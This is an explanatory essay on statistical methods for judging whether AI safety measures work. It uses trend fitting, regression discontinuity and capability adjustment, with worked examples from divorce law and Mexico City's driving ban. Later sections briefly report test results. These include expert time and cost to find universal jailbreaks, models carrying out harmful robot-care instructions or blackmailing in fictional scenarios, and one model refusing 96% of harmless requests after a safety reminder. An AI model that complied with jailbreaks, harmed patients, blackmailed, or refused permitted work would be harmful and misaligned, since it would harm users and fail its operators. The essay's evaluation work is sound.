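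The choice between levels and logs matters for a single series too, because a constant percentage fall is a curve in levels and a straight line in logs. If a company's unsafe actions start at 60 per 1,000 and fall by 20% every quarter for twelve quarters, the trend is linear only in logs. If the company introduces an ineffective measure after quarter 6, a regression in levels with a step and a linear trend estimates that it added 3 unsafe actions per 1,000. The same regression in logs correctly estimates no effect.

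Data from before the intervention can help an evaluator choose between raw values and logs. If the general level moved substantially in that period, the evaluator can check whether the difference between the groups or their ratio stayed constant. If it barely moved, both forms will fit about equally well, and the evaluator should report both. Logs also can't be used for a quarter with no unsafe actions, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

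### Where the dispute stands

Researchers have come to accept Wolfers's argument about method. When Abadie and colleagues reanalysed divorce from 1958 to 1998, they started with a single-step estimate of −0.22, with a standard error of 0.16, then estimated a separate effect for each year relative to reform, including the years before it. The effect was about +0.3 for the first seven years, turned negative after nine, and ended near −0.4. The single-step estimate had averaged the early increase and later decrease, making it look as if reform had no effect.

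The coefficients for the years before reform, which Friedberg's single-step regressions didn't include, are a check on whether the states were already on different paths. Meer and West used future minimum wages for a similar check. Abadie and colleagues found that the pre-reform coefficients stayed around zero and rarely exceeded 0.1 in either direction, which suggests that there was little for state trends to correct in levels.

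The check required states that never reformed during the period. When Abadie and colleagues dropped those states, the whole path of estimated effects tilted up or down depending on which extra coefficient they set to zero. If every state in the sample reforms, the years since reform equal the calendar year minus the reform year, so the data can't separate a steadily growing effect from combined differences between states and years.

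Lee and Solon agreed that researchers should estimate how the effect changes over time, but warned that this weakens the evidence, especially with state trends. A regression with a step and a trend relies on a sudden jump when the law changes. If the effect can vary from year to year and each state can follow its own trend, the jump is still informative about the first years, but estimates of later effects depend heavily on how the baseline is assumed to continue.

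It is still unclear whether the laws raised divorce at all. Lee and Solon objected to using levels and population weights, and Abadie and colleagues used both, so the objections apply to the newer results too. The long-run decline is even less certain. Wolfers extended his data to 1998 and estimated that divorce was lower by 0.73 per 1,000 from year 25 onwards. He then allowed national changes to affect states differently according to how common divorce had been there in 1950, and the estimate shrank to −0.04. The apparent decline may therefore just reflect states with little divorce catching up. The same adjustment cut the estimate for the first two years from 0.28 to 0.15, with a standard error of 0.09 that does not account for serial correlation.

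Researchers agree much more widely that the laws were not the main reason divorce became so common. Even Friedberg attributed only 17% of the rise in divorce between 1968 and 1988 to the laws.

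## How flexible should the trend be, and over what period?

Friedberg and Wolfers had annual data from many states, and the trends they argued about were straight or gently curved. An evaluator with daily data from a single city or company can fit a much more flexible curve. This helps if the baseline isn't straight, but a more flexible curve can also more easily mimic the intervention's effect. Economists ran into this problem when they studied a driving ban in Mexico City.

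### Did the driving ban clean the air?

On 20 November 1989, Mexico City began banning most vehicles from the road on one weekday each week, from 5am to 8pm, based on the last digit of the licence plate. The ban started all at once, and nearly everyone complied. No comparable city had pollution records for the period, so evaluators had to build the counterfactual from Mexico City's own data.

In *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, Davis (2008) used eight years of monitoring data from around the start of the restrictions and controlled for time with a seventh-order polynomial. Across all the pollutants and specifications he tried, he found no evidence that the restrictions had improved air quality. He did find evidence that they had increased the number of vehicles in circulation.

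Salas (2010), in *Evaluating Public Policies with High Frequency Data*, revisited this work and showed that reasonable changes in method could overturn its conclusion. He estimated that pollution fell by 12% to 18% in the first months and then gradually rose. This would make sense if drivers had few ways around the ban at first but could buy a second car later.

Gallego, Montero and Salas (2012), in *The Effect of Transport Policies on Car Use*, concentrated on carbon monoxide, 97% of which came from vehicles. They compared the two years before the ban with the two years after it and estimated separate effects for different times of the week:

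| Change in carbon monoxide | First month | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Morning peak | −13% | +11% |
| Off-peak | −9% | +9% |
| Weekends | No fall | About +20% |

The weekend estimates support the explanation about second cars. The ban didn't apply at weekends, so it had no immediate effect on those days, but people could drive their second cars then.

Iracheta Carroll (2020), in *Air Quality, Mobility and Metropolitan Policy*, used difference-in-differences and also found an early improvement, which reversed after about six months. One of his comparisons used Sundays as the untreated group, which probably understates the long-run harm because the additional cars would have raised pollution on Sundays too.

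None of these researchers found a lasting improvement, but they disagree about whether the ban worked in the first months. This matters because Gallego and colleagues recommend short bans during episodes of very bad pollution, which makes sense only if the ban worked at first. Resources' *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City* roughly estimates that the permanent ban costs vehicle owners over $300 million a year.

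### The estimate changes with the order

Gallego and colleagues suggest that Davis's results may differ from theirs because he used a seventh-order polynomial, because he didn't separate the data by hour of the day and monitoring station, or both.

A simple calculation shows how much the order of the polynomial can matter. Suppose carbon monoxide had no underlying trend and the ban's effect followed the morning-peak estimates. It was −13% for a month, rose in a straight line to +11% by the end of the first year, and then stayed there. Fitting a single step and a polynomial to noiseless data for four years on each side of the start gives these estimates:

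| Trend terms | Estimated effect of the ban |
|---|---|
| None | +7.8% |
| Linear or quadratic | −0.4% |
| Cubic or quartic | −6.7% |
| Fifth or sixth order | −11.3% |
| Seventh order | −14.1% |

The true average effect over the four years is +7.8%, which the regression without a trend gets right. With a linear trend, the early fall and the later rise almost cancel out, and the ban appears to have no effect. As the polynomial becomes more flexible, the regression relies more on days close to the start of the ban, so the estimate moves towards the first month's effect and eventually overshoots it.

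Davis's seventh-order polynomial should therefore have shown a large fall if pollution followed this path, so the polynomial's order probably isn't enough to explain why he found no improvement. Combining all hours of the day may have diluted the effect, since the ban didn't apply for nine of them. The polynomial also made his estimates less precise. A seventh-order trend leaves only 7.5% of the step's variance unexplained, so with equal noise the standard error is 3.7 times as large as without a trend.

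### Why dates differ from other thresholds

Davis's method adapts regression discontinuity, a design for policies that apply on only one side of a threshold. *Regression Discontinuity in Time* (Hausman and Rapson, 2017) gives the example of a rule that requires pollution controls at power plants above 1,000 megawatts. An evaluator can compare plants of 990 megawatts with plants of 1,010, which are probably similar in other ways. With data on more plants, the evaluator can compare plants even closer to the threshold.

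When the threshold is a date, there is only one day just before it and one just after. Measuring the outcome every hour adds little if neighbouring hours are nearly the same, which is the serial correlation problem that also affected the divorce data. To get much more information, the evaluator has to use data from further before and after the date. Most of the 14 published studies that Hausman and Rapson examined used at least two years of data, and several used eight or more.

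Other things change over such long periods. Mexico City closed a major oil refinery in March 1991, and stricter standards for new cars followed later that year. Even a short period can mislead, because the ban began on a Monday at the start of winter, when carbon monoxide usually rises. An evaluator comparing dates needs to control for weather and the day of the week to avoid bias, unlike one comparing similar power plants.

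The short-run and long-run effects can also differ because pollution lingers. If half of each day's pollution remains the next day, a policy that cuts daily emissions by 0.2 units eventually cuts the amount in the air by 0.4. In general, if a share α remains from one day to the next, the long-run effect is the first day's effect divided by 1 − α. An estimate from several years of data will usually be closer to the long-run effect than to the first day's.

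Hausman and Rapson tested what happens when an effect disappears. To daily ozone readings from 108 American monitors, they added an artificial policy that cut ozone by about 18% (0.2 on the log scale), and they repeated this for ten random starting dates. When the effect was permanent, all their methods gave average estimates between −0.18 and −0.21.

When the effect lasted only one year, an eight-year polynomial gave an estimate of −0.27, which is larger than the effect at any point in the data. The same method gave −0.16 when random noise replaced the ozone readings.

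The order of the polynomial explains this difference. Hausman and Rapson chose the order using a standard criterion that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra terms. This led to about a sixth-order polynomial for the ozone data and usually a straight line for the noise. For noiseless data with a one-year effect of −0.2, a sixth-order trend gives an estimate of −0.27 and a linear trend gives −0.16, matching the simulations. Choosing the order by a criterion based on fit can therefore make the estimated effect less accurate.

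### Distant data can have too much influence

In *Why High-Order Polynomials Should Not Be Used in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2014), Gelman and Imbens object to high-order polynomials in any regression discontinuity study, whether or not the threshold is a date. One of their examples is a summer programme for students who scored below a cut-off in mathematics or reading. The evaluator wants to estimate its effect by comparing students just below the cut-off with those just above it.

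A polynomial fitted to all the students can give a lot of weight to those far from the cut-off. The highest-scoring students were 168 points above it, so their results reveal little about students near it. If the average weight on their side of the cut-off is 1, their weights are:

| Order of the polynomial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the highest-scoring students | −4.5 | 17.1 | −16.3 | 8.3 | −3.7 | 1.3 |

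With a second-order polynomial, better results among these students would raise the estimated average just above the cut-off. Switching to a third-order polynomial would make the same results lower that estimate, though nothing about the students or the programme justifies the reversal.

Dates have the same problem. In an eight-year regression like Davis's, with one polynomial and the policy starting at the midpoint, the last day of data is four years after the start. Its weight is −2 times the average weight of the days after the start with a linear trend, 2.7 times with a cubic, −3.2 times with a fifth-order trend and 3.7 times with a seventh-order trend.

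These weights also make the results depend on the polynomial's order. In the summer-school data, polynomials of orders three to six gave effects between 0.069 and 0.112, while fits that used only students near the cut-off gave 0.063 and 0.080. The difference was smaller in a second set of summer-school data, where the polynomials gave 0.164 to 0.209 and the fits near the cut-off gave 0.176 to 0.196.

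In both datasets, the worst estimate came from a straight line fitted to all the students. It gave −0.167 in the first, suggesting that the programme did harm, and 0.024 in the second. Choosing a lower order isn't enough if the data cover a wide range. Gelman and Imbens recommend using a low order and only nearby data.

They also argue that the confidence intervals from high-order polynomials are too narrow. To test this, they used records of 15,992 people's earnings, in which later earnings rose smoothly with earlier earnings. They chose 5,000 thresholds at random and estimated the effect of crossing each one, although there was no intervention at any of them. A 95% interval should exclude zero in only about 5% of such tests. They report that with high-order polynomials, the share was often substantially higher.

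### Fitting a line to a short period

The usual alternative is a local linear fit. The evaluator chooses a distance from the threshold, called the bandwidth, discards data further away, and fits a straight line to the remaining data on each side. The estimated effect is the gap between the two lines at the threshold. Some versions also give less weight to data near the edges of the period.

This works because a short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. In Hausman and Rapson's test of a one-year effect, local fits with 30 days on either side gave average estimates of −0.19 and −0.18, close to the true initial effect of −0.2. But individual estimates varied much more than those from the eight-year polynomial, with a standard deviation between 0.26 and 0.29 compared with 0.11.

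Hausman and Rapson suggest a compromise for outcomes that depend on the season or day of the week. The evaluator first uses the full record to estimate and remove those patterns, then fits local lines to what remains. Otherwise, the evaluator would have to estimate the Monday effect from only eight or nine Mondays.

A local fit suits the daily logs of a company's agents. If the company uses the same model for a month before and a month after introducing a safety measure, a sudden change on the starting date can't be due to a change of model. In version A of the invented example, the underlying rate would fall by only about 1 unsafe action per 1,000 tasks in a month.

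Splitting the records into days tells the company more about timing but doesn't add any tasks, so each day's rate is noisy. If the quarterly rate has random noise with a standard deviation of 2, the daily rate has a standard deviation of about 19, because each day contains so few tasks. A local fit with 30 days on each side would then have a standard error of about 10, which is far too large to detect version A's true effect of −6. Even with a full quarter on each side, the standard error is 5.7.

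This method works even worse for model releases. A developer that releases a model every three months has only two releases in the six months before a safety measure and two in the six months after. A straight line on each side passes exactly through its two points, so the evaluator can't estimate the noise. To get more releases, the evaluator has to include models from further before and after the measure, and the comparison is no longer local.

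A local fit also estimates only the immediate effect. In version C, where the measure's effect grows by 1 each quarter, a fit to the first month would show almost no effect. That estimate might be accurate for the first month, but it would be a poor reason to drop the measure.

The evaluator also has to compare the two lines on the same date, or the gap will include some of the underlying change. In version A, comparing quarter 6 with quarter 7 gave −9 instead of −6. With daily data, the same mistake would change the estimate by only about 0.03.

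### The case for forecasting from earlier data

Low-order polynomials can still be useful over longer periods if the evaluator fits them only to data from before the intervention. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner make this case in *Forecasted Treatment Effects* (2023). Their method, which doesn't need an untreated group, forecasts what would have happened to each person or organization without the policy, subtracts the forecast from the actual outcome, and averages the differences.

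The individual forecasts can be inaccurate as long as they are right on average. Suppose a company makes a forecast for each of 400 customers, and each forecast is typically wrong by 10 unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks. If the errors are independent and average zero, the average of the forecasts is typically wrong by only 0.5 unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks.

An effect that grows or fades can't distort the fitted trend, just as it can't when each quarter has a separate coefficient. On the assumed path for Mexico City, a flat or linear trend fitted to the earlier years would correctly show both the initial fall and the later rise.

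The most important condition is that no unforecastable change affects all customers after the intervention. If a new model lowers every customer's rate by 10 in quarter 8, the average forecast will be too high by 10. Adding more customers won't help, because all their errors are in the same direction. This condition often fails for AI agents, since a developer may move all its customers to a new model at once. Steady progress from regular releases would be easier to forecast, as long as it continued at the same pace.

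The order of the polynomial also has to stay low because forecasts quickly become imprecise. For one company with six quarters of earlier data and quarterly noise of 2, the standard errors of the estimated effects are:

| Trend fitted to quarters 1–6 | Effect in quarter 7 | Effect in quarter 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Linear | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Quadratic | 4.1 | 23 |
| Cubic | 7.5 | 144 |

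The accelerating fall in unsafe actions in the earlier example is exactly quadratic, so a quadratic forecast would remove the bias. But its standard error in quarter 12 would be 23, which makes the estimate useless. The method becomes much more practical with many customers whose errors are independent.

### Checking the choice of trend

Readers can learn a lot from how the estimate changes across several polynomial orders and periods. Hausman and Rapson found that 79% of the studies they examined varied at least one of these, but only 43% varied both. Some studies compared only high orders, such as seven and eight. If a policy starts at the midpoint of evenly spaced data, those two orders give the same estimate, so their agreement isn't evidence that the result is robust.

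Estimates from short and long periods can differ and both be correct. In Mexico City, the ban may have reduced pollution for a few months and increased it later. If the estimates change in a way that a gradual effect would explain, the evaluator should estimate a separate effect for each interval, as Wolfers did.

Plotting the outcome with each fitted trend, after removing the effects of factors such as weather, can also reveal problems. The curve may bend sharply near the intervention or at the ends of the data, or the residuals may stay above or below zero for long stretches. But noise can hide a serious problem. In Hausman and Rapson's simulations, the end of the artificial effect after a year wasn't visible in the residuals.

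People may change their behaviour before a policy officially begins, or a company may test a safety measure on some agents before launching it. Leaving out the days closest to the start can reduce this problem. If doing so changes the estimate a lot, the evaluator should find out what happened on those days.

Another useful check is to repeat the analysis for a placebo date, when nothing happened. Gallego and colleagues did this with an imaginary driving ban two years before the real one. If the estimated effect is large, the trend is probably wrong or the standard errors are too small. With a long record, the evaluator can try many placebo dates and count how often the estimate is as large as the one for the real date. These tests should use only data from before the intervention, because otherwise the real effect can distort them. Only 29% of the studies in Hausman and Rapson's review used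 any placebo test.

A placebo test is much weaker with a short record. In the accelerating-fall example, where the safety measure does nothing, fitting separate lines before and after quarter 6 gives a false effect of −3.6. A placebo test after quarter 3, using only the first six quarters, gives a false effect of −0.9. With quarterly noise of 2, the standard error of that placebo estimate is 4.5, so the company would almost certainly miss the problem. Even a much longer record couldn't rule out an effect from a new model that arrived on the same day as the safety measure, because no placebo date would include that change.

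## Can one adjust for measured capability instead of the date?

The date only stands in for the things that change with it. If unsafe actions would have fallen anyway because the models were improving, the evaluator can put a capability score into the regression in place of the date:

safety score = a + c × capability + d × measure + error

Each observation can be one quarter of a company's records or one model in a comparison of many. Capability is the model's score on an index such as Epoch AI's. The measure variable equals 1 if the safety measure was in use and 0 otherwise. The coefficient c is the change in the safety score that goes with one more point of capability, and d is the average difference in the safety score between cases with and without the measure at the same level of capability.

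That difference equals the measure's effect only if safety changes linearly with capability, the measure does not change the capability score, and nothing else that affects safety differs between the two groups at equal capability.

In version A of the invented example, suppose capability rises by 3.5 index points a quarter, which is Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year. The regression then gives −0.86 unsafe actions per index point and an intervention effect of −6. This is the same effect as with the time trend, because capability that rises at a constant rate is a linear function of the date.

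The two controls give different answers when capability grows unevenly. Suppose the company runs one model through quarter 7 and then switches to a better one that lowers the rate of unsafe actions by 18. The measure again starts after quarter 6 and lowers the rate by 6. A regression with a step for the measure and a linear time trend estimates the measure's effect at −13.3, because a straight line can't fit the sudden drop in quarter 8. Adjusting for the capability index instead gives the correct −6, because the index also jumps in quarter 8.

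Adjusting for a capability index only works if safety changes with the index. GPT-5.1 had twice GPT-5's safe rate at almost the same index score, so the adjustment would have removed almost none of that difference.

### Which safety scores move with capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely common safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. Their method has three steps:

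1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most across the models. Each model's value of this sum is its capability score. This one number captured 71% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings (the Spearman correlation).

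The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with them is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.40 as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 0.89 |
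| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
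| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks they examined followed capability closely. The direction of the correction therefore depends on the outcome being measured. Even without any safety measure, a newer model would probably have scored higher on TruthfulQA, so a raw comparison overstates the measure's benefit. It would probably have scored lower on the sycophancy test, so a raw comparison there understates the benefit.

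The correlation doesn't give the size of the correction, which is c multiplied by the gain in capability. If every model scores between 70 and 72 on a benchmark, capability can account for at most two points, even if the rankings match perfectly. nostalgebraist raised a similar point in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post that summarizes the paper. adamk, who contributed to the paper, agreed that how much the scores vary also matters.

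These findings come from models of early 2024, when Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B were among the most capable in the sample. According to the post, TruthfulQA scores had been less closely correlated with scale among weaker models. An evaluator working in 2026 needs to re-estimate c from current models.

### Did capability make the models safer, or did safety work?

Another reader, shash42, objected that capable models also tend to be newer, so their developers had more safety research to draw on. The correlations might therefore reflect how AI happened to develop rather than a property of the benchmarks. For example, if developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP would turn positive. A researcher could also lower a correlation by choosing models that had received more safety work.

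adamk accepted most of this. He replied that the correlations aren't evidence of a causal link, that they depend on which models and capability benchmarks the researcher picks, and that they may not hold for later models or new safety techniques. He defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models improve. He also thought the method made most sense within one class or family of models, where the training is similar.

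I think that's a fair defence of the paper's purpose, but it leaves a problem for anyone who wants to use the slope as a control.

Whether the slope should include the effect of other safety work depends on what the evaluator is testing. A company that buys models and adds its own approval rule wants to know what would have happened without the rule. The developers' safety training would have come with each new model anyway, so it belongs in the baseline. A developer testing its own safety training needs to keep the effect of that training out of the baseline. If more capable models have usually received more of the training, c already contains part of its effect, and adjusting for capability removes that part from d.

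Ren and colleagues don't expect adjustment to become a reliable habit in any case. In earlier research on robustness, some researchers proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them. They prefer outcomes that exclude capability by design, and their best example is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of it, is the sum of two parts:

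Brier score = squared calibration error + a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate

Across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but 0.20 with calibration error alone, so an evaluator who uses calibration error has much less to adjust for.

### Stronger models don't always have stronger safeguards

In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so a linear fit on GPQA scores accounts for only about 10% of the variation in attack success rates.

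AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into building, testing and deploying them. The weak correlation doesn't prove this, because AISI didn't include a measure of effort in the comparison. But its testers also found large differences between recent systems from different developers, and between types of request to the same system. These differences are hard to explain by general capability.

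Tests of other behaviour have also found weak or inconsistent links with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and LMArena scores, which come from users' votes. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's circumstances, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

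Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the link between capability and an outcome depends on both the outcome and the choice of models. They measured capability by combining GPQA with MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, capability correlated at 0.60 with success at simulated retail tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, but chance could explain the change.

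Estimating c from a handful of models is risky because small samples can be very misleading. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude.

Their results also fit AISI's explanation. After they adjusted for capability, models from different developers still differed considerably in safety, although most developers contributed only a few models. Developers who invest heavily in safety are probably also more likely to adopt a new measure, so d would include some of the effect of their other safety work, however accurately the regression adjusts for capability.

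### Why a 40-fold increase isn't a trend

AISI also reported how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to comply with many kinds of harmful request. They needed 10 minutes for one leading system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. Computer Weekly described this as an increase from minutes to several hours across multiple model generations, which makes it sound like steady progress.

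Two systems are too few to establish a trend. If the increase continued at the same rate, the time needed to break a system would double about every five weeks, and a system released a year after the second would take more than 11,000 hours to break. Both tests also concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI found much less progress in other areas.

Differences between developers can be just as large at a single point in time. In July 2026 the security non-profit FAR.AI ran the same tests on four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), its press release, puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts their cost above $14,200. Someone who tested Grok one month and Claude the next would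 see the cost rise more than 200-fold, even if neither model had changed.

The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, published in May 2026, reports that AISI's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. That test concerned hacking, so its time can't be compared with the earlier seven hours. Estimating a trend would require AISI to publish times for many systems tested in the same area by similarly skilled testers, and to name each system's developer.

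### What does a release date stand for?

Some studies have no capability score and use the model's size and release date instead. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a robot in a simulated patient room, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Another AI model judged whether each response violated principles of medical ethics. The average violation rate was 54%.

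Newer models violated the principles less often, with a Spearman correlation of −0.612 between release date and violation rate. The correlation was weaker among proprietary models alone (−0.403) and among open-weight models alone, whose parameters anyone can download (−0.463). The overall correlation is probably stronger partly because the sample's newer models include more proprietary ones, which had a median violation rate of 24%, compared with 73% for open-weight models.

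To separate size from date, Nakao and Takemoto fitted both at once to 45 open-weight models:

violation rate = constant + b₁ × log of size + b₂ × release date + difference between model families + error

| Change in the model | Change in violation rate, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation larger (log scale) | −10.5 | −15.4 to −5.5 |
| One standard deviation newer | −13.0 | −17.6 to −8.5 |

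They suggest that the effect of release date, with size held constant, points to better alignment methods. That is plausible, but size is a poor substitute for capability. They also cite an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a model would perform like one about eleven times its size released a year earlier. The date coefficient therefore includes capability gains that the size variable misses, along with better safety training, better data and anything else that changed between January 2024 and April 2026.

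This is a problem for anyone who wants to control for release date. If a safety technique spread through the industry over those two years, the date coefficient includes part of its effect, and controlling for date would remove that part from the estimate. Meer and West found the same problem when minimum wage studies control for state trends.

Including both a capability score and the date would help separate their effects but reduce precision. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. If the ordinary correlation is similar, the date accounts for about 77% of the variance in capability. Adding the date to the regression would then roughly double the standard error of c, if the noise stayed the same.

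### When capability and the measure arrive together

In the earlier example, the company switched models one quarter after it introduced the measure. The old model ran with the measure only in quarter 7, so the estimate of −6 comes entirely from comparing that quarter with the six before it. With quarterly noise of 2, the standard error is 2.2, compared with 1.2 for a simple before-and-after comparison. If the effect had grown by 1 each quarter, as in version C, the estimate would have been −1.

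If the company had switched models in quarter 7, the regression couldn't have produced an estimate, because the capability index and the measure variable would have changed in that quarter and at no other time. No amount of data from before and after the switch could show how much of the improvement came from each.

Comparisons across many models can have the same gap. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores because filters blocked the harmful prompts before they reached the model. If only the most capable models have such filters, the evaluator has no equally capable model without one to compare them with. The regression then extends a straight line fitted to weaker models, so the accuracy of d depends on whether that line would also hold for more capable models without filters.

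Replacing the index with a variable for each model release doesn't solve this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of how much code a company's developers produced, included a variable that switched on at each of three model releases. It then repeated the analysis with a placebo date in August 2025, when no model came out, and found an effect as large as those of the real releases. Employees had been using AI more every month, and the release variables captured that trend.

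### When the measure changes capability

Some safety measures make a model more or less capable. Capability is then a post-treatment variable, meaning one the intervention can change, and adjusting for it can remove part of the intervention's effect from the estimate.

Suppose the measure in version B removes one of the agents' tools, which sets their capability back by two quarters of progress. Each quarter of progress in version B adds 3 unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks, so the setback prevents 6. The measure prevents another 12 in other ways, for a total of 18. If the company scores its agents' capability with the measure switched on, the regression estimates an effect of only −12, because it attributes the other 6 to weaker agents.

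In version A, where progress makes the agents safer, the bias goes the other way. If the measure sets capability back by one quarter of progress, the lost capability adds 3 unsafe actions, so the measure must prevent 9 in other ways for the total effect to be −6. The regression gives −9, which makes the measure look better than it is.

Both estimates describe the effect the measure would have if it left capability unchanged. A company deciding whether to keep the measure usually needs the total effect instead.

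Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the instructions of 17 models with high violation rates. One of these, a small medical model called MedGemma 4B, went from refusing 7% of harmless instructions to refusing 96%, an extreme example of lost capability. A capability test with the reminder in place would probably rank MedGemma with far weaker models, and the regression would compare its safety with theirs.

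The evaluator can avoid this by scoring the model's capability without the intervention. That is easy for a filter or an approval rule, which the company can switch off. It is harder for safety training, because the developer must have kept and tested a copy of the model from before that training.

Lost capability can also raise the safety score directly. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models they compared, was the safest on this test. How closely capability tracks the outcome can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Across eight agents that operate phones, *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports that capability has a correlation of 0.91 with one outcome measure and 0.24 with another.

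### When the index is noisy

An index score estimates capability with some error. Random error in a control variable biases the estimated effect of the intervention, as well as making it less precise.

Suppose the company in version A moves to a slightly better model every quarter, so that capability rises steadily. Each model's index score contains its own random error, and 90% of the variance in the scores over the twelve quarters is true capability. On Epoch AI's scale, this corresponds to a typical error of about 4 points, compared with a total gain of 38.5 points. The bias arises as follows:

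1. The measure variable absorbs the average difference between the two periods, so the regression has to estimate c from changes within each period.
2. Capability varies much less within six quarters than over all twelve. If one unit is a quarter's progress, its variance is 2.9 within each period and 11.9 overall. The variance of the error is 1.3 in both cases.
3. Within each period, true capability therefore makes up only 2.9 / (2.9 + 1.3) = 69% of the variance in the index. The error shrinks the estimated slope by the same proportion, from −3 to −2.06 per quarter of progress.
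4. The midpoints of the two periods are six quarters apart, so the regression attributes a fall of 2.06 × 6 = 12.4 to capability. The true figure is 18.
5. The missing 5.6 goes to the measure, whose estimated effect becomes −11.6 instead of −6.

This is the result in large samples, such as the combined records of many companies in the same position. The next table shows the same calculation for other levels of accuracy and for version B.

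| Share of index variance that is true capability | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −6 | −18 |
| 99% | −6.7 | −17.3 |
| 95% | −9.2 | −14.8 |
| 90% | −11.6 | −12.4 |
| 80% | −15.1 | −8.9 |
| 0% (same as no adjustment) | −24 | 0 |

A noisy index corrects only part of the bias in the before-and-after comparison. Even at 90%, the measure in version A looks almost twice as effective as it is, and the measure in version B looks about a third less effective than it is.

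Measured capability can realistically be around 90% accurate. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a correlation of 0.93 between its capability scale and Epoch AI's across 504 models. If the two scales had independent errors of equal size, about 93% of the variance in each would come from differences in true capability. That share could be lower, because scales that draw on the same benchmarks can share errors. It would also be lower for a company whose models span a narrower range of capability than those 504.

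The error also varies between models. On the scale in *The Price of Intelligence*, scores for models released in 2024 are about twice as imprecise as those for models released in 2026, because developers and leaderboards now test leading models on more benchmarks. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between the best models as scores bunch together. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, and 29 of them had high or very high levels of this problem.

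An evaluator who knows how noisy the index is can divide the estimated slope by 0.69 and recalculate the effect, which gives −6 again. But this correction is sensitive to the assumed accuracy. If the evaluator believes that 95% of the index's variance comes from true capability when the real figure is 90%, the corrected estimate is −9.3 instead of −6. The correction also assumes that the errors are random, so it doesn't help if the index measures the wrong ability, such as knowledge of science when the agents' safety depends on planning.

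The date, unlike the index, has no measurement error. In version A a linear time trend gives exactly −6, so it does better than an index with 90% accuracy. The index is more useful when capability jumps, as it did when the company switched models in quarter 8. The company used only two models, so any two different scores would give the same estimate, as would a separate constant for each model. A constant per model has no measurement error and also accounts for differences in safety training that a capability index misses, but it requires records of at least one model both with and without the measure.

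## What can models, users or tasks without the measure tell us?

Companies seldom apply a safety measure to every model, user and type of request on the same day, so they often have records of one model both with and without it. The models, users or requests that don't have the measure can serve as a concurrent control, an untreated group that the evaluator measures over the same period and with the same test. Difference-in-differences then removes any trend the treated and untreated groups share, but any other trend stays in the estimate, so the choice of control group matters a great deal.

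| Untreated group | Shared trends it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that haven't adopted the measure | Industry-wide progress, published safety techniques, more skilled attackers | Each developer's own releases, safety training and pace |
| Users of the same product who don't have the measure yet | New models, new graders and anything else that reaches all users at once | Differences in what the two sets of users do and how fast their habits change |
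| Requests to the same model that the measure doesn't cover | New models and growth in the number of users | Progress in one kind of request only, and people switching between kinds |

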